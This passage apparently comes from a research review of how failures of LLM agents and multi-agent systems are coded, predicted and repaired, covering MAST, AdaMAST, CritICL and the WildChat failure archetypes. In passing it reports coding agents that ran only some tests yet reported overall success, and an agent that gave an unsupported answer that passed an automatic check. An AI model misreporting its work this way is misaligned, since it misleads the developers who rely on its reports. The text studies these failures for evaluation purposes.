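These tests mostly concern *features*, the components of a network's activity that Heap and colleagues studied. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that combined detection and fuzzing scores have a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores and require about a fifth as much text. Using less text makes them practical for millions of features, but the correlation is too low to treat the scores as interchangeable.

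The choice of texts matters as much as the task. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating texts from ten levels of activation and 50 random texts. Including weaker activations makes it harder for a description to pass by fitting only the strongest examples. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a model chose the right description from ten options 80% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The nine wrong options described other features, so the task may have been easy when those features were unrelated to the texts. Replacing the wrong options with slightly altered versions of the right description would be a harder test of its wording.

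Shuffling the descriptions is a useful control for whether a scoring model uses them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), one model clearly did: its detection accuracy was 0.80 with the right descriptions and 0.50, chance level, when each feature had another feature's description. But the paper warns that the test items contain other cues, so the scores can rank scoring models without measuring how good a description is. In a related test, a scorer achieved 0.48 on passages stitched together from separate snippets and 0.33 on natural text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the testing pipeline. Scores for failure descriptions would need the same controls before being compared across studies.

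### Early warnings in debates between agents

Developers would find a description especially useful if it helped them catch a failure while there was still time to prevent it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried this in October 2026 with debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They built a codebook from 3,211 failed debates and chose three of its codes to predict:

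- **Premature consensus**: the agents agree before they have properly checked the answer.
- **Failed recovery after disagreement**: the agents disagree and never settle the issue on its merits.
- **Failed recovery after an unknown answer**: an agent declines to answer, and later declines again or copies another agent without considering the evidence.

In 304 debates, a language model labelled the round in which each error began. Pitre and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict, after each round, whether the error would begin in the next one. It used only the pattern of answers, such as how many agents had changed their answers, and the agents' stated confidence. For comparison, GPT-4.1-mini did the same task after reading the discussion so far and short definitions of the errors.

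The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a round just before an error above a round that doesn't precede one. Random ranking would give 0.5.

| Error | GPT-4.1-mini with definitions | Simple rule | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Failed recovery after an unknown answer | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

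The simple rule used only the round number, whether the agents disagreed and how many different answers they had given. It predicted the first two errors almost as well as the trained model did, which suggests that the stage of the debate and the amount of disagreement account for much of what can be predicted about them.

The definitions alone barely helped GPT-4.1-mini on those two errors. This result understates what a language model could do, because GPT-4.1-mini was already an old, small model and could answer only yes or no, which tends to lower its AUROC. Still, a definition that lets a coder recognise an error afterwards may not describe the signs that come before it.

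The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because the third error can, by definition, happen only after an agent has declined to answer, and the trained model had access to the number of agents that had answered. A rule that warned whenever an agent declined did about as well overall. The rule caught 92% of the affected debates, and 74% of its warnings were correct. The trained model caught 74% of the affected debates, and 88% of its warnings were correct.

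For premature consensus, the trained model caught 69% of the affected debates, and 60% of its warnings were correct. The labels were uncertain, though. When the language model labelled premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions, kappa between the two runs was only 0.62. This measures how consistently one language model applies the label, and people might disagree with both sets of labels.

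It is also unclear whether preventing these errors would prevent wrong answers. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but the prompt for labelling the failed debates presupposed a failure, while the prompt for the successful ones didn't reveal the outcome. The 304 debates in the early-warning test allow a fairer comparison, because they included one correct and one incorrect debate on each question, and the labelling model wasn't told which was which. All three errors were almost equally common in the correct and incorrect debates, so even an accurate warning of premature consensus would do little to predict whether the agents would reach a wrong answer. The original difference may come partly from the questions, since harder ones could produce both more premature agreement and more wrong answers.

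## Repairs guided by descriptions

Most people who describe a failure want to fix it. Suppose a developer reads that a coding agent "submits its work without running the tests", adds an instruction to run them, and finds that the agent now solves more tasks. That result could support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **The description helped**: the agent improved more than it would have with different text or none.
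- **The description was sufficient**: the developer needed nothing else, such as the traces or a hint about where to intervene.
- **The description was true**: the agent really had been failing because it skipped the tests.

The new instruction might work only because it makes the agent reread the task, in which case the description would be helpful but false.

### What a fair test compares

A fair test keeps the system, tasks, budget and repair procedure the same and changes only the description. It needs several comparison groups because an improvement can have several causes besides the description.

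| What the system gets instead of the description | Explanation this tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but the same number of attempts | The system got lucky on a later attempt |
| A general instruction to check its work | Any pause for review would have helped |
| Free-text criticism of the same failure | Any diagnosis would have done as well |
| A description of some other failure, equally long | Extra text or general advice was enough |

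Luck alone can look like a successful repair. If an agent has failed 100 tasks but has a 10% chance of solving each one on any new attempt, and it gets three more attempts at each, it will solve about 27 of them without any repair.

The test should also use new tasks, because a description based on failures at particular tasks may contain hints for solving those tasks. Some of the new tasks should be of a kind the system already handled well, to check whether the repair broke anything.

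### ChatDev's chief executive

ChatDev is a group of agents that play the staff of a software company. Cemri and colleagues, who developed MAST, noticed that the chief product officer could end a conversation without the chief executive's agreement, which MAST codes as "Disobey Role Specification". They changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, and report that this contributed to a 9.4% increase in overall task success.

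This repair required somebody to read ChatDev's traces to learn which agent had stepped outside its role and when, because the failure code covers any agent that does so.

The diagnosis also may not fully explain a gain this large, since disobeying a role accounts for only 1.5% of the failures in MAST's full dataset. These failures may be much more common in ChatDev, or the chief executive's final review may also catch other mistakes. Having a different agent make the final decision would help separate these explanations. If success rose just as much, the extra review would explain the gain.

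Cemri and colleagues don't present the fix as a general solution. They think isolated fixes are often not enough to make such systems reliable, and that the systems may need to be redesigned.

### Codes derived from a system's own traces

MAST uses the same fourteen codes for every system, so it has no codes for failures specific to a particular job, such as a programming agent choosing a quick method for a problem that needs a more thorough one. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* presents AdaMAST, which several of MAST's developers built to address this. AdaMAST generates a new codebook for each system without people writing codes or labeling traces.

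A language model first reads a sample of the system's traces to identify the subject matter, the agents' roles and recurring problems. It then proposes codes under three headings, according to what a developer would have to change:

- **System-level** codes concern the software that connects and runs the agents.
- **Role-specific** codes concern how one agent does its job.
- **Domain-specific** codes concern knowledge of the task.

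Further steps merge duplicates and reject codes that the traces don't support. Across 203 codebooks, these steps reduced the median number of codes from 24 to 20. Codebooks for six domains overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.14.

AdaMAST tests each codebook before use by having four LLM coders apply it to five held-out traces. It accepts the codebook if the coders' average kappa is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

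This check is weaker than it sounds because kappa measures only whether the coders agree on the three broad headings, and they settle on a shared list of errors before sorting them under those headings. Revising the codebook and stopping at the first good score also biases kappa upward.

### Agreement with experts

Agreement between language models can't show that the codes are correct, so AdaMAST was tested on TRAIL, a set of 117 agent traces that four software engineers had labelled using 20 hand-written categories. AdaMAST produced 29 codes for these traces without access to the labels. Four language models then labelled the traces twice, once with AdaMAST's codes and once with the hand-written categories. Their agreement with the engineers was 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 with the hand-written categories.

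This result is surprising because the engineers had used the hand-written categories themselves. AdaMAST's codes may have given the models more specific things to look for. Six of the codes, including one for mixing up dates, correspond to the single TRAIL category "Incorrect Problem Identification".

The comparison covers only three broad areas of failure, though: reasoning, planning and system problems. Knowing that an agent had a planning problem isn't enough to decide what to change. On TRAIL's 20 categories, the models' agreement with the engineers was only about 0.34, even after they had cited evidence and discussed their answers.

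The 0.682 also depends on how the researchers combined the four models' labels. They counted an area as present if at least one model marked it. Requiring two models lowers the figure to 0.500, and requiring three lowers it to 0.307. When the models cited evidence and discussed their labels, the result was much less sensitive to this choice, and kappa was 0.725 with two models required.

### Predicting success from the codes

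The AdaMAST paper also tested whether a codebook helps a model predict if a run succeeded. It gave two Qwen3.5 models a new run with a codebook, the traces it was based on, or neither. It scored the predictions by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

On graduate-level mathematics problems, the smaller model scored 0.900 with no background and 0.900 to 0.925 with a codebook, depending on how many traces AdaMAST had used to write it. The larger model scored 0.850 with no background and 0.825 to 0.858 with a codebook. On command-line tasks, a codebook left both models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. The codes therefore added very little to the information the models already had from the run.

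They were a good substitute for the traces, however. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model did significantly better with the codebook than with ten or more full traces. On the command-line tasks, the codebook and the traces worked about equally well, although the codebook added about 1,200 tokens (pieces of text), compared with about 114,000 for the traces.

When the researchers made the models check the mathematics runs for each code before predicting, balanced accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real faults in successful runs and wrongly concluded that those runs had failed. Such faults are common in successful runs. On 17 command-line tasks that an agent solved only some of the time, successful runs had a median of three codes and failed runs had a median of four.

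Some codes predict failure much better than others. Of 150 sessions with a coding agent, 12 contained "Edit overbroad patch footprint", which means changing files unrelated to the fix, and 11 of those failed. In 61 sessions, the agent ran only some of the tests and reported overall success, but only 41% of those sessions failed, not much more than the 34% failure rate across all sessions. Repairing the most common failure might therefore help little.

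### Does the codebook improve repairs?

The clearest repair test in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* used 50 software bugs and SWE-agent, an agent running on GPT-5. In one of four groups, the agent worked without reviews. In the other three, it had to stop and review its work after exploring the code, after its first edits and before submitting. For these reviews, it wrote free-text criticism in one group, looked for MAST's fourteen failure types in another, and looked for AdaMAST's failure types in the third.

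The researchers did a similar test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5. In each group, the agent attempted the same number of tasks three times each, for a total of 150 sessions. This test had no free-text group.

| Reviews based on | SWE-agent, solved of 50 | Claude Code, solved of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 25 (50%) | 96 (64.0%) |
| Free-text criticism | 30 (60%) | not tested |
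| MAST | 34 (68%) | 101 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST | 35 (70%) | 106 (70.7%) |

For SWE-agent, AdaMAST and MAST differ by only one task, which is no reason to prefer either codebook. AdaMAST's five-task advantage over free text is also weak evidence. Even if its group solved every task that the free-text group solved and five more, an exact test on the paired results would give p = 0.06. Its ten-task advantage over no reviews is harder to attribute to chance, but some of it comes from having reviews of any kind.

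AdaMAST had another advantage, because its codes for SWE-agent, unlike MAST's, came from runs on the same 50 tasks. Some of its codes might therefore describe difficulties specific to those tasks.

In Claude Code, the agent solved its task in ten more sessions with AdaMAST than without reviews, with gains of five tasks in one run, four in another and one in the third. These gains came from tasks the agent could already solve occasionally. No task went from never solved without AdaMAST to solved every time with it, and the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose only from 27 to 28.

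A better-controlled test used 133 questions that required calculations from documents. Both groups had the same reviews and opportunities to correct their work, but only one had AdaMAST's codes. The group with the codes answered 69 questions exactly right, against 59 for the other (p ≈ 0.10). When answers could be off by up to 5%, the counts were 85 and 84, so most of the apparent benefit came from turning nearly correct answers into exact ones.

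### Which failures went away

If a codebook works because its descriptions are true and sufficient, the failures it names should become less common. For SWE-agent, "unclean patch contents", where the agent leaves things in its patch that don't belong there, was the main failure in 13 runs without reviews and in none with AdaMAST. But "ad-hoc validation only", where the agent checks its fix too superficially, rose from 12 runs to 14.

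The difference makes sense because an agent that reads "unclean patch contents" can look at its patch and delete what shouldn't be there. An agent told that its validation is superficial still has to work out which tests would expose its mistake, and the description doesn't help with that.

Claude Code shows the same problem. In one run of the 50 tasks, the agent reported a partial test run as overall success in 21 sessions without reviews and in 23 with AdaMAST, even though AdaMAST's codebook lists this failure. The agent still solved five more tasks with AdaMAST, so something other than fixing this failure must explain most of the improvement.

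### Wrong codebooks and plain prose

AdaMAST's codes also guided a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system and keeps the better versions. On all five sets of problems tested, the final systems scored 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher with AdaMAST's diagnoses than with free-text reflection. On the largest set, 655 mathematics problems, accuracy was 91.9% with AdaMAST, 89.5% with MAST and 87.9% with free-text reflection.

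The last comparison comes from one search per method. The free-text search ended after 26 rounds, while AdaMAST's ran for 97 and made its last two big improvements in rounds 69 and 89. AdaMAST was already ahead by round 26, but its final lead also reflects the extra rounds.

A control with the wrong codebook gives some evidence that a codebook's content matters. On about 40 science questions, the rewritten systems scored 37.8% with the right codebook, 35.6% with one written for mathematics and 33.3% with one written for competitive programming. The right codebook therefore led the mathematics one by about one question and the programming one by about two.

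Using the wrong codebook did not make a selector worse at choosing the best of five completed attempts at a command-line task. For one agent, the selector chose a successful attempt 73.0% of the time with the right codebook and 74.2% with one written for mathematics olympiads. A version with five codes did as well as one with all 44. The selector also used general signs of trouble, such as the number of errors, and the developers think its success came mostly from these.

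Another control presented the same evidence in three formats. The rewritten systems averaged 56.7% on 30 mathematics problems with feedback as codes, 61.1% with a prose summary and 56.7% with raw excerpts from the traces. Individual runs ranged from 50% to 70%, so these averages don't show that prose is better, but they suggest that a diagnosis doesn't need named codes to be useful. The developers accept this and argue that the benefit of a codebook is that it can be written once and used for many purposes.

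### Finer and coarser codes

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the wrong-description control. Its method, CritICL, improves a large model's answers by showing it mistakes made by smaller models of the same family. GPT-4o-mini labels each mistake with failure modes, such as skipping a logical step, and writes a critique of it. Its labels agreed reasonably well with people's on 100 examples (κ = 0.74, compared with 0.80 between people).

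The large model then receives a few of these mistakes with their critiques before it answers a new question. In the simpler version of the method, the examples cover the smaller models' most common failure modes, regardless of the question.

Wu and colleagues compared this version with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH, a test of 5,000 problems, and its average over four mathematics tests.

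| Examples shown to the model | MATH | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct solutions | 80.5% | 56.8% |
| Correct solutions chosen to suit the question | 81.1% | 57.4% |
| Mistakes with general critiques | 81.4% | 57.7% |
| Mistakes with shuffled failure labels | 81.6% | 57.8% |
| Matched mistakes, 8 failure modes | 82.7% | 58.7% |
| Matched mistakes, 20 failure modes | 84.0% | 59.9% |
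| Matched mistakes, 45 failure modes | 83.3% | 59.3% |

With shuffled labels, the model still received mistakes and critiques, but they no longer matched the intended failure modes. It gained 1.1 points on MATH, about a third of the full 3.5-point gain. The other two thirds came from matching the mistakes and critiques to the failure modes, which is good evidence that the descriptions helped.

The MATH results are the most reliable because that test is much larger than the two competition sets in the average. Some of the figures for the competition sets are also puzzling. For example, Wu and colleagues report 24.6% on AIME 2025, but a single set of answers to its 30 problems can only give a multiple of 3.3%.

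Coarser and finer sets of codes both did worse than the set of 20. Broad codes retrieve less relevant mistakes, and narrow codes leave few examples to choose from. The gap between 20 and 45 codes is only 0.7 points on MATH, so it could be partly chance. The gap also reflects how many examples the method has for each code, which wouldn't affect a developer who reads a finer codebook and then changes the system.

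Having the model answer each question five times and taking the most common answer was almost as effective as CritICL. This method scored 83.2% on MATH, compared with CritICL's 84.0% (p = 0.018), and the differences on the other individual tests were not significant. CritICL's main advantage is that it needs only one answer per question, and it used about 22% fewer tokens on MATH.

A description can evidently help even when it doesn't apply to the question the model is answering. Another version of CritICL first predicts which failure modes a question is likely to cause, and it did slightly worse than the version that gives the same general warnings for every question.

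### Repair or luck?

A system that fails a task may succeed on a later attempt by chance. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this possibility. The researchers collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks and built a tool that records every response from a model or another program. The tool can replay a failed run exactly up to a chosen step, change something there and let the run continue. Because the earlier steps are the same in both runs, luck in those steps can't explain a different result.

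Three people independently labelled each failure with four categories based on MAST.

| Category | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Unresolved error or missing information | 0.72 |
| Broken task constraint | 0.70 |
| Mismatch between plan, action and outcome | 0.69 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.37 |

Stalled progress is hard to recognise because repeating a step can be sensible. Coders were supposed to count a repeated step only after it was clear from the trace that the current plan couldn't work, and they can easily disagree about when that happened. A fourth person made the final decisions and added 123 labels that none of the other three had given. Of these, 86 were for stalled progress, so the final count for this category depends heavily on one person's judgement.

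Luan and colleagues then compared six methods for repairing the failures. Three methods restarted the whole task up to three times, and the other three replayed the run and intervened once.

| Method | Failures repaired | Recorded API calls |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with no guidance | 37 (6.90%) | 1,021 |
| Restart with a prompt to reflect | 23 (4.29%) | 915 |
| Restart with a critic's advice | 20 (3.73%) | 875 |
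| Intervene at the last step | 7 (1.31%) | 715 |
| Intervene at a random step | 20 (3.73%) | 822 |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 108 (20.15%) | 1,328 |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again, but these were weak forms of both. The agents saw their failed answer and a general prompt, and the "critic" was the same piece of advice for every task. The result doesn't show that specific free-text criticism is useless.

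The most successful method used rules and a language model to find the first step with clear symptoms of one of the four categories. The agent then received the category name, quoted evidence from the trace and a request to revise that step. When prompted at a random or final step instead, the agent received only a general request to check the task and correct any problem.

Choosing the step and describing the symptom together clearly worked better than the alternatives, but the test can't separate their effects, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Two more groups would separate them, one given a general request at the suspicious step and the other given the wrong category at the same step. If the general request worked just as well, the description would have helped only by showing where to intervene.

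The restarts with no guidance had three attempts and the intervention at a suspicious step had one, but the intervention used about 30% more recorded calls. The restarts averaged less than one recorded call per attempt, so some attempts may have ended early, or some calls may be missing from the logs. On restarting, the agents were also asked for only a final answer and a short note about evidence, which may have discouraged them from carrying out the task. Even so, the suspicious-step method repaired more than twice as many failures per recorded call as the restarts did.

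### When an accepted answer isn't a repair

Luan and colleagues also restarted each of 54 originally successful tasks three times. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A single success after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the system will succeed next time.

One restart produced a correct answer without fixing the original problem, which was missing evidence. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it extracted didn't contain the weather records. The restarted run didn't have the records either, but it answered 30% from general historical patterns, and the automatic check accepted the answer. A description such as "answers without the required evidence" would have been true of both runs, although only the first counted as a failure.

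Program repair has the same problem, because a patch can pass all the tests and still be wrong. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, studied how GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair 832 real Java bugs. Two people compared 812 of the patches with the developers' fixes and found that 72.7% were faulty. About 16% of the faulty patches had passed every test. These figures imply that roughly three in ten of the passing patches in the sample were wrong, though some may have been valid alternatives to the developers' fixes.

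In one case, a program crashed when it tried to copy an empty series of data. The developers replaced the faulty copying method, while Claude's patch kept it and added a special case for empty series. "Crashes when copying an empty series" accurately describes the symptom and was enough to produce a patch that passed the tests, but it doesn't identify what the developers thought was wrong.

### Does better understanding lead to better fixes?

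Cai and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the bugs they were repairing. They asked the models to identify the tests that exposed a bug, predict which lines of code those tests would run, or write new tests for the same bug. They checked the answers by running the programs.

Before discussing their differences, the two people who classified the errors agreed well about what was wrong with the patches (κ = 0.82) but only moderately about what the models had misunderstood (κ = 0.49). This makes the counts of each kind of misunderstanding less reliable. It doesn't affect the results on whether the models' answers were correct, because the researchers checked that by running code.

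Models that understood a bug better were more likely to produce a passing patch. When GPT-5's patch passed, its average score for identifying the relevant tests was 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.21 when its patch failed. For predicting which lines would run, the scores were 0.87 and 0.75. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of right answers it found.)

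But many cases didn't follow this pattern. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the new tests that came with a passing patch were invalid, while 26% to 43% of those that came with a failing patch were valid. Easy bugs could also explain much of the pattern, since a simple bug is easier to understand and to fix.

GPT-5 produced a passing patch for 26.3% of the bugs when it received only the faulty code, and for 55.9% when it also had to predict which lines the tests would run. But the model received the tests that exposed the bug only in the second case, so the difference doesn't establish that making the prediction helped. A fair comparison would give it the same tests without asking for the prediction.

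Another comparison covered 404 bugs. For each bug, the models received several batches of tests, some of which included a test that exposed the bug. GPT-5 repaired 59 bugs only when it had such a test and 36 only when it didn't. For Claude, the numbers were 17 and 50. This surprising result may reflect the number of attempts, because a bug counted as repaired if any batch led to a passing patch, and there were probably more batches without a relevant test than with one. Researchers could find out whether correct information about a failure improves the repair by giving the models as many attempts with a relevant test as without one, and by sometimes telling them that an unrelated test exposed the bug.

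## Coverage of failures in systems in use

Coders can agree perfectly and still leave most failures undescribed. When a failure fits none of the codes, two careful coders both answer "no" to every code, and that counts as agreement. Suppose they apply three codes to 200 failures, give the same codes to the same 50, and give no code to the other 150. Kappa is 1.00 for every code, but the codes cover 25% of the failures.

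### Measuring what a codebook misses

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of failures placed in a residual category such as "other". *Harness-IF* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow instructions, reports that the keyword sorting used in its earlier drafts, which had twelve groups, left 19.2% of failures unclassified. This share also depends on the instructions given to annotators, because those who have to pick the nearest category will leave almost no failures unclassified.

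A stricter method is to have people who haven't seen the codebook describe the failures. Pitre and colleagues had three annotators describe what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates between agents, then matched the descriptions to their codes. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% fitted a detailed code and 98.1% fitted one of the six broad categories. The annotators couldn't have overlooked a failure just because the codebook had no name for it. But Pitre and colleagues did the matching themselves, and an outside coder might have accepted fewer matches.

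Researchers can also keep reading new cases and see whether they still need new codes. Social scientists call the point at which new cases add little or nothing *saturation*. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, give a procedure for interviews that would also work for failures:

$$\text{new information}=\frac{\text{new codes in the latest run of cases}}{\text{codes found in the first few cases}}$$

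In their example, the first four interviews produce 37 codes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more (19% of the first 37), interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%). The researcher stops there because the percentage of new codes has fallen below 5%.

On three real sets of interviews, researchers following the 5% stopping rule would typically have found only 62% to 83% of the codes in the full set.

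The missing codes are usually rare, so they may account for few failures. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate their share. If each of $N$ randomly chosen failures has one code, and $f_1$ codes have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next failure will have a new code is about $f_1/N$. With 24 codes that appeared once among 400 failures, the chance is 6%.

Researchers can easily overstate saturation, the point at which new data stop producing new codes, when they measure it after finishing the codebook. Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their failed debates and found that 50 debates contained about 81% of their 26 most detailed codes, 500 contained 95%, and 2,000 contained 99%. The full set necessarily contains 100% because the codes came from it. The language model that consolidated the codes was also told not to keep "tiny one-off labels", so it probably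 dropped the codes for some rare failures before saturation was measured.

### A codebook built from papers and GitHub

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) aims to cover a wider range of failures than debates or benchmarks produce. It studies systems in which a language model plans a task, uses tools, looks at the results and revises its work. Its codebook, published in October 2026, draws on 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers report faults and propose changes to code.

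They first labelled each failure in the papers in their own words. They merged labels that named the same mechanism and split those that covered different causes or remedies. Then they applied these codes to the GitHub failures and set aside any that didn't fit. They added a new code only when several GitHub failures shared a mechanism, so a failure that occurred only once could remain without a specific code. After each change they rechecked the earlier cases, and they froze the codebook when they found no more recurring gaps.

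The finished codebook has 65 types of failure. Coders also record the source of each failure (the agent, something outside it, or both), the stage of work at which it arose, and the capability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions.

Agreement in a pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so Li and colleagues rewrote the rules before the main coding. A second person then practised on separate cases and coded 230 failures without seeing the existing labels.

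| What the coders judged | 150 GitHub failures (κ) | 80 failures from papers (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

An agreement score of 0.65 is respectable for a choice among 65 types, but it falls just short of the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. The second coder's separate training makes the result more credible, but the 230 failures came from the material that Li and colleagues had used to build the codebook.

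They also froze the codebook and applied it to 69 failures from 12 papers published after their original search. All but one, "context collapse", fitted an existing type, giving a coverage of 98.6%, with a 95% interval of about 92% to almost 100%.

This is encouraging, but the 65 types include general labels for failures with a clear source but an unclear mechanism, so a failure can fit the codebook without being usefully described. Of the failures from GitHub, 6.4% received the general label for problems outside the agent. Some of these might have received a specific label if the reports had been fuller, so the use of a general label can reflect incomplete reports as well as missing types. The later failures also all came from papers, and new failures from GitHub might have fitted the codebook less well.

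### How much would MAST have covered?

Li and colleagues then checked how many of their failures MAST's fourteen codes could cover, first by comparing the two codebooks type by type. Types with no counterpart in MAST accounted for 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of the failures from papers. So even coders who agreed perfectly on MAST's codes could leave nearly two thirds of these GitHub failures undescribed.

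One reason for this is that MAST's developers built it for groups of cooperating agents, whereas almost half of the GitHub failures came from outside the agent, for example from an online service that had stopped working. All fourteen MAST codes have at least one counterpart among the 65 types, but MAST makes finer distinctions than they do about how agents work together.

Li and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures one by one and judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them (78%). The comparison of types put 33 of the same 50 (66%) outside MAST, so sampling explains only a little of the gap between 63% and 78%. The two methods agreed on 36 failures. These totals imply that both methods put 29 failures outside MAST and 7 inside it. The individual readings alone put another 10 outside, and the comparison of types alone put another 4 outside.

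Agreement was 36 out of 50, but chance alone would give about 29 or 30, and kappa is only 0.32. The overall percentages don't show all of this disagreement, because the 10 disagreements in one direction and the 4 in the other partly cancel out.

A type of failure can match a MAST code even though some failures of that type don't. For example, "repeats a failed action" might match MAST's code for repeated steps, but one failure of this type could involve an ordinary program retrying a broken connection, with no agent making a decision. A type can also have no matching code even though one of its failures includes a mistake that MAST names. Reading each case avoids both problems, but the reader still has to decide how broadly to apply a definition.

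"Fits no code" therefore needs a written rule and independent coders, like any other code, and a coverage figure should be reported with the coders' level of agreement. Outside coders would be particularly useful here, because Li and colleagues were comparing MAST with their own codebook.

### Failures that users don't mention

Developers file reports on GitHub when they notice something wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines failures that are *invisible*, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The study used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

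The two researchers first explored the conversations separately, guided by rough labels from a Claude model. Each then reviewed 100 transcripts, and they settled on eight recurring patterns, or archetypes. In the "confidence trap", the AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. In the "silent mismatch", it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. In the "walkaway", the conversation ends without a solution and the user says nothing about it. The "mystery failure" covers failures that none of the other seven explains.

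At first, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read each transcript and assigned the archetypes directly. Kappa on 10,000 transcripts was 0.52. Potts and Sudhof found this unsatisfactory and split the work into two stages. Three models tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63, such as "factual error" or "user repeats request". The final coder chose archetypes from a summary of those tags, without seeing the conversation. Kappa rose to 0.81, compared with 0.68 when the coders received both the summary and the transcript.

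The higher figure may not mean better coding, because both final coders read the same summary. They no longer had to agree on what had happened in the conversation, only on which archetype suited the tags. The models' kappa was 0.92 for the confidence trap, but only 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence, the two tags it depends on. Agreement between models also doesn't show whether people would apply the archetypes in the same way.

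Claude Opus 4.6 found a failure in 63% of the conversations and classed 79% of those failures as invisible. It labelled only 10 conversations "mystery failure", which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the archetypes miss few failures.

That conclusion is too strong. The coder was instructed to use the category "sparingly" and to prefer another archetype that fitted "even partially". The walkaway archetype also fits very easily, because 63% of the conversations contain only one user message, and an unsatisfactory answer with no reply looks like a walkaway whatever went wrong. The final coder saw only the tags, so a failure that none of the 63 signals captured would probably have counted as a success instead of a mystery.

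(The reported agreement on mystery failures is puzzling too. A kappa of 0.84 with 93% raw agreement implies that both coders used the label on roughly a third of the sample. That row of the results may really describe conversations with no failure.)

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the archetypes still applied to newer models by having four such models answer 2,000 of the original one-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most failures were still invisible. But no users saw the new answers, so none could have objected to them. Even in the original data, excluding one-message conversations lowers the invisible share of failures from 79% to 50%.

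### The same archetypes in later conversations

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) applied the archetypes to 26,958 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, and the mix looked much the same as before. This is weaker support than a fresh test would give, because over a fifth of the conversations, those from the first six months, came from the first study with their labels already attached. Potts and Sudhof labelled the later ones with the same models and prompts, including the instruction to avoid "mystery failure". A test of coverage would have people describe a sample of the later failures without seeing the archetypes, as Pitre and colleagues did with debates.

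In the follow-up, another Claude model rated how skilfully each user worked with the AI. The most skilled users had failures in more of their conversations than the least skilled (64% against 24%), but a smaller share of those failures was invisible (22.1% against 85.6%). Skilled users took on harder tasks and objected more often when something went wrong.

Part of this pattern comes from the labels themselves, because the model counted refining and questioning answers as signs of skill, and the same behaviour makes failures visible. The results also depend on which conversations are in the sample. Before this analysis, Potts and Sudhof removed two unusual groups that together made up 22% of the sample, one built around a popular prompt for generating images and the other apparently from a bot in an online game.

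### Broad and narrow codes

*Harness-IF* replaced its twelve groups with three broad classes based on what the broken rule required. Every rule belongs to a class, so every failure is classified. But 77.1% of the failures are "shortfalls", meaning roughly that the agent didn't do something it should have done, and a developer can't tell from this what to change. Shortfalls make up such a large share mostly because most of the rules require actions. Agents broke those rules only slightly more often (23.8% of the time) than rules that set limits (20.8%).

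In the study of debates, the code "recovery or correction failure" applies to 94.9% of failed debates. It means that the group doesn't detect or repair a mistake, or loses a better answer it already had. Nearly every debate that ends with a wrong answer fits this definition, so the code adds little information beyond the fact that the debate failed.

Narrower codes can help developers find where to make a repair. About 65% of the GitHub failures in Li and colleagues' study arose while the agent was carrying out actions, such as calling a tool. Of these, 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent itself. Li and colleagues inspected 50 of these failures and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 came from outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten there. The other seven came from the agent, and developers fixed four of them in the agent. The numbers are small, but these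 codes indicated where to look for a fix better than "a tool call failed" would have.

Narrow codes often don't suit other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's codes, including the one for losing the conversation history, don't apply there because they assume a shared process. Other codes change meaning. For instance, withholding information might be a failure towards a partner but loyalty to the agent's owner.

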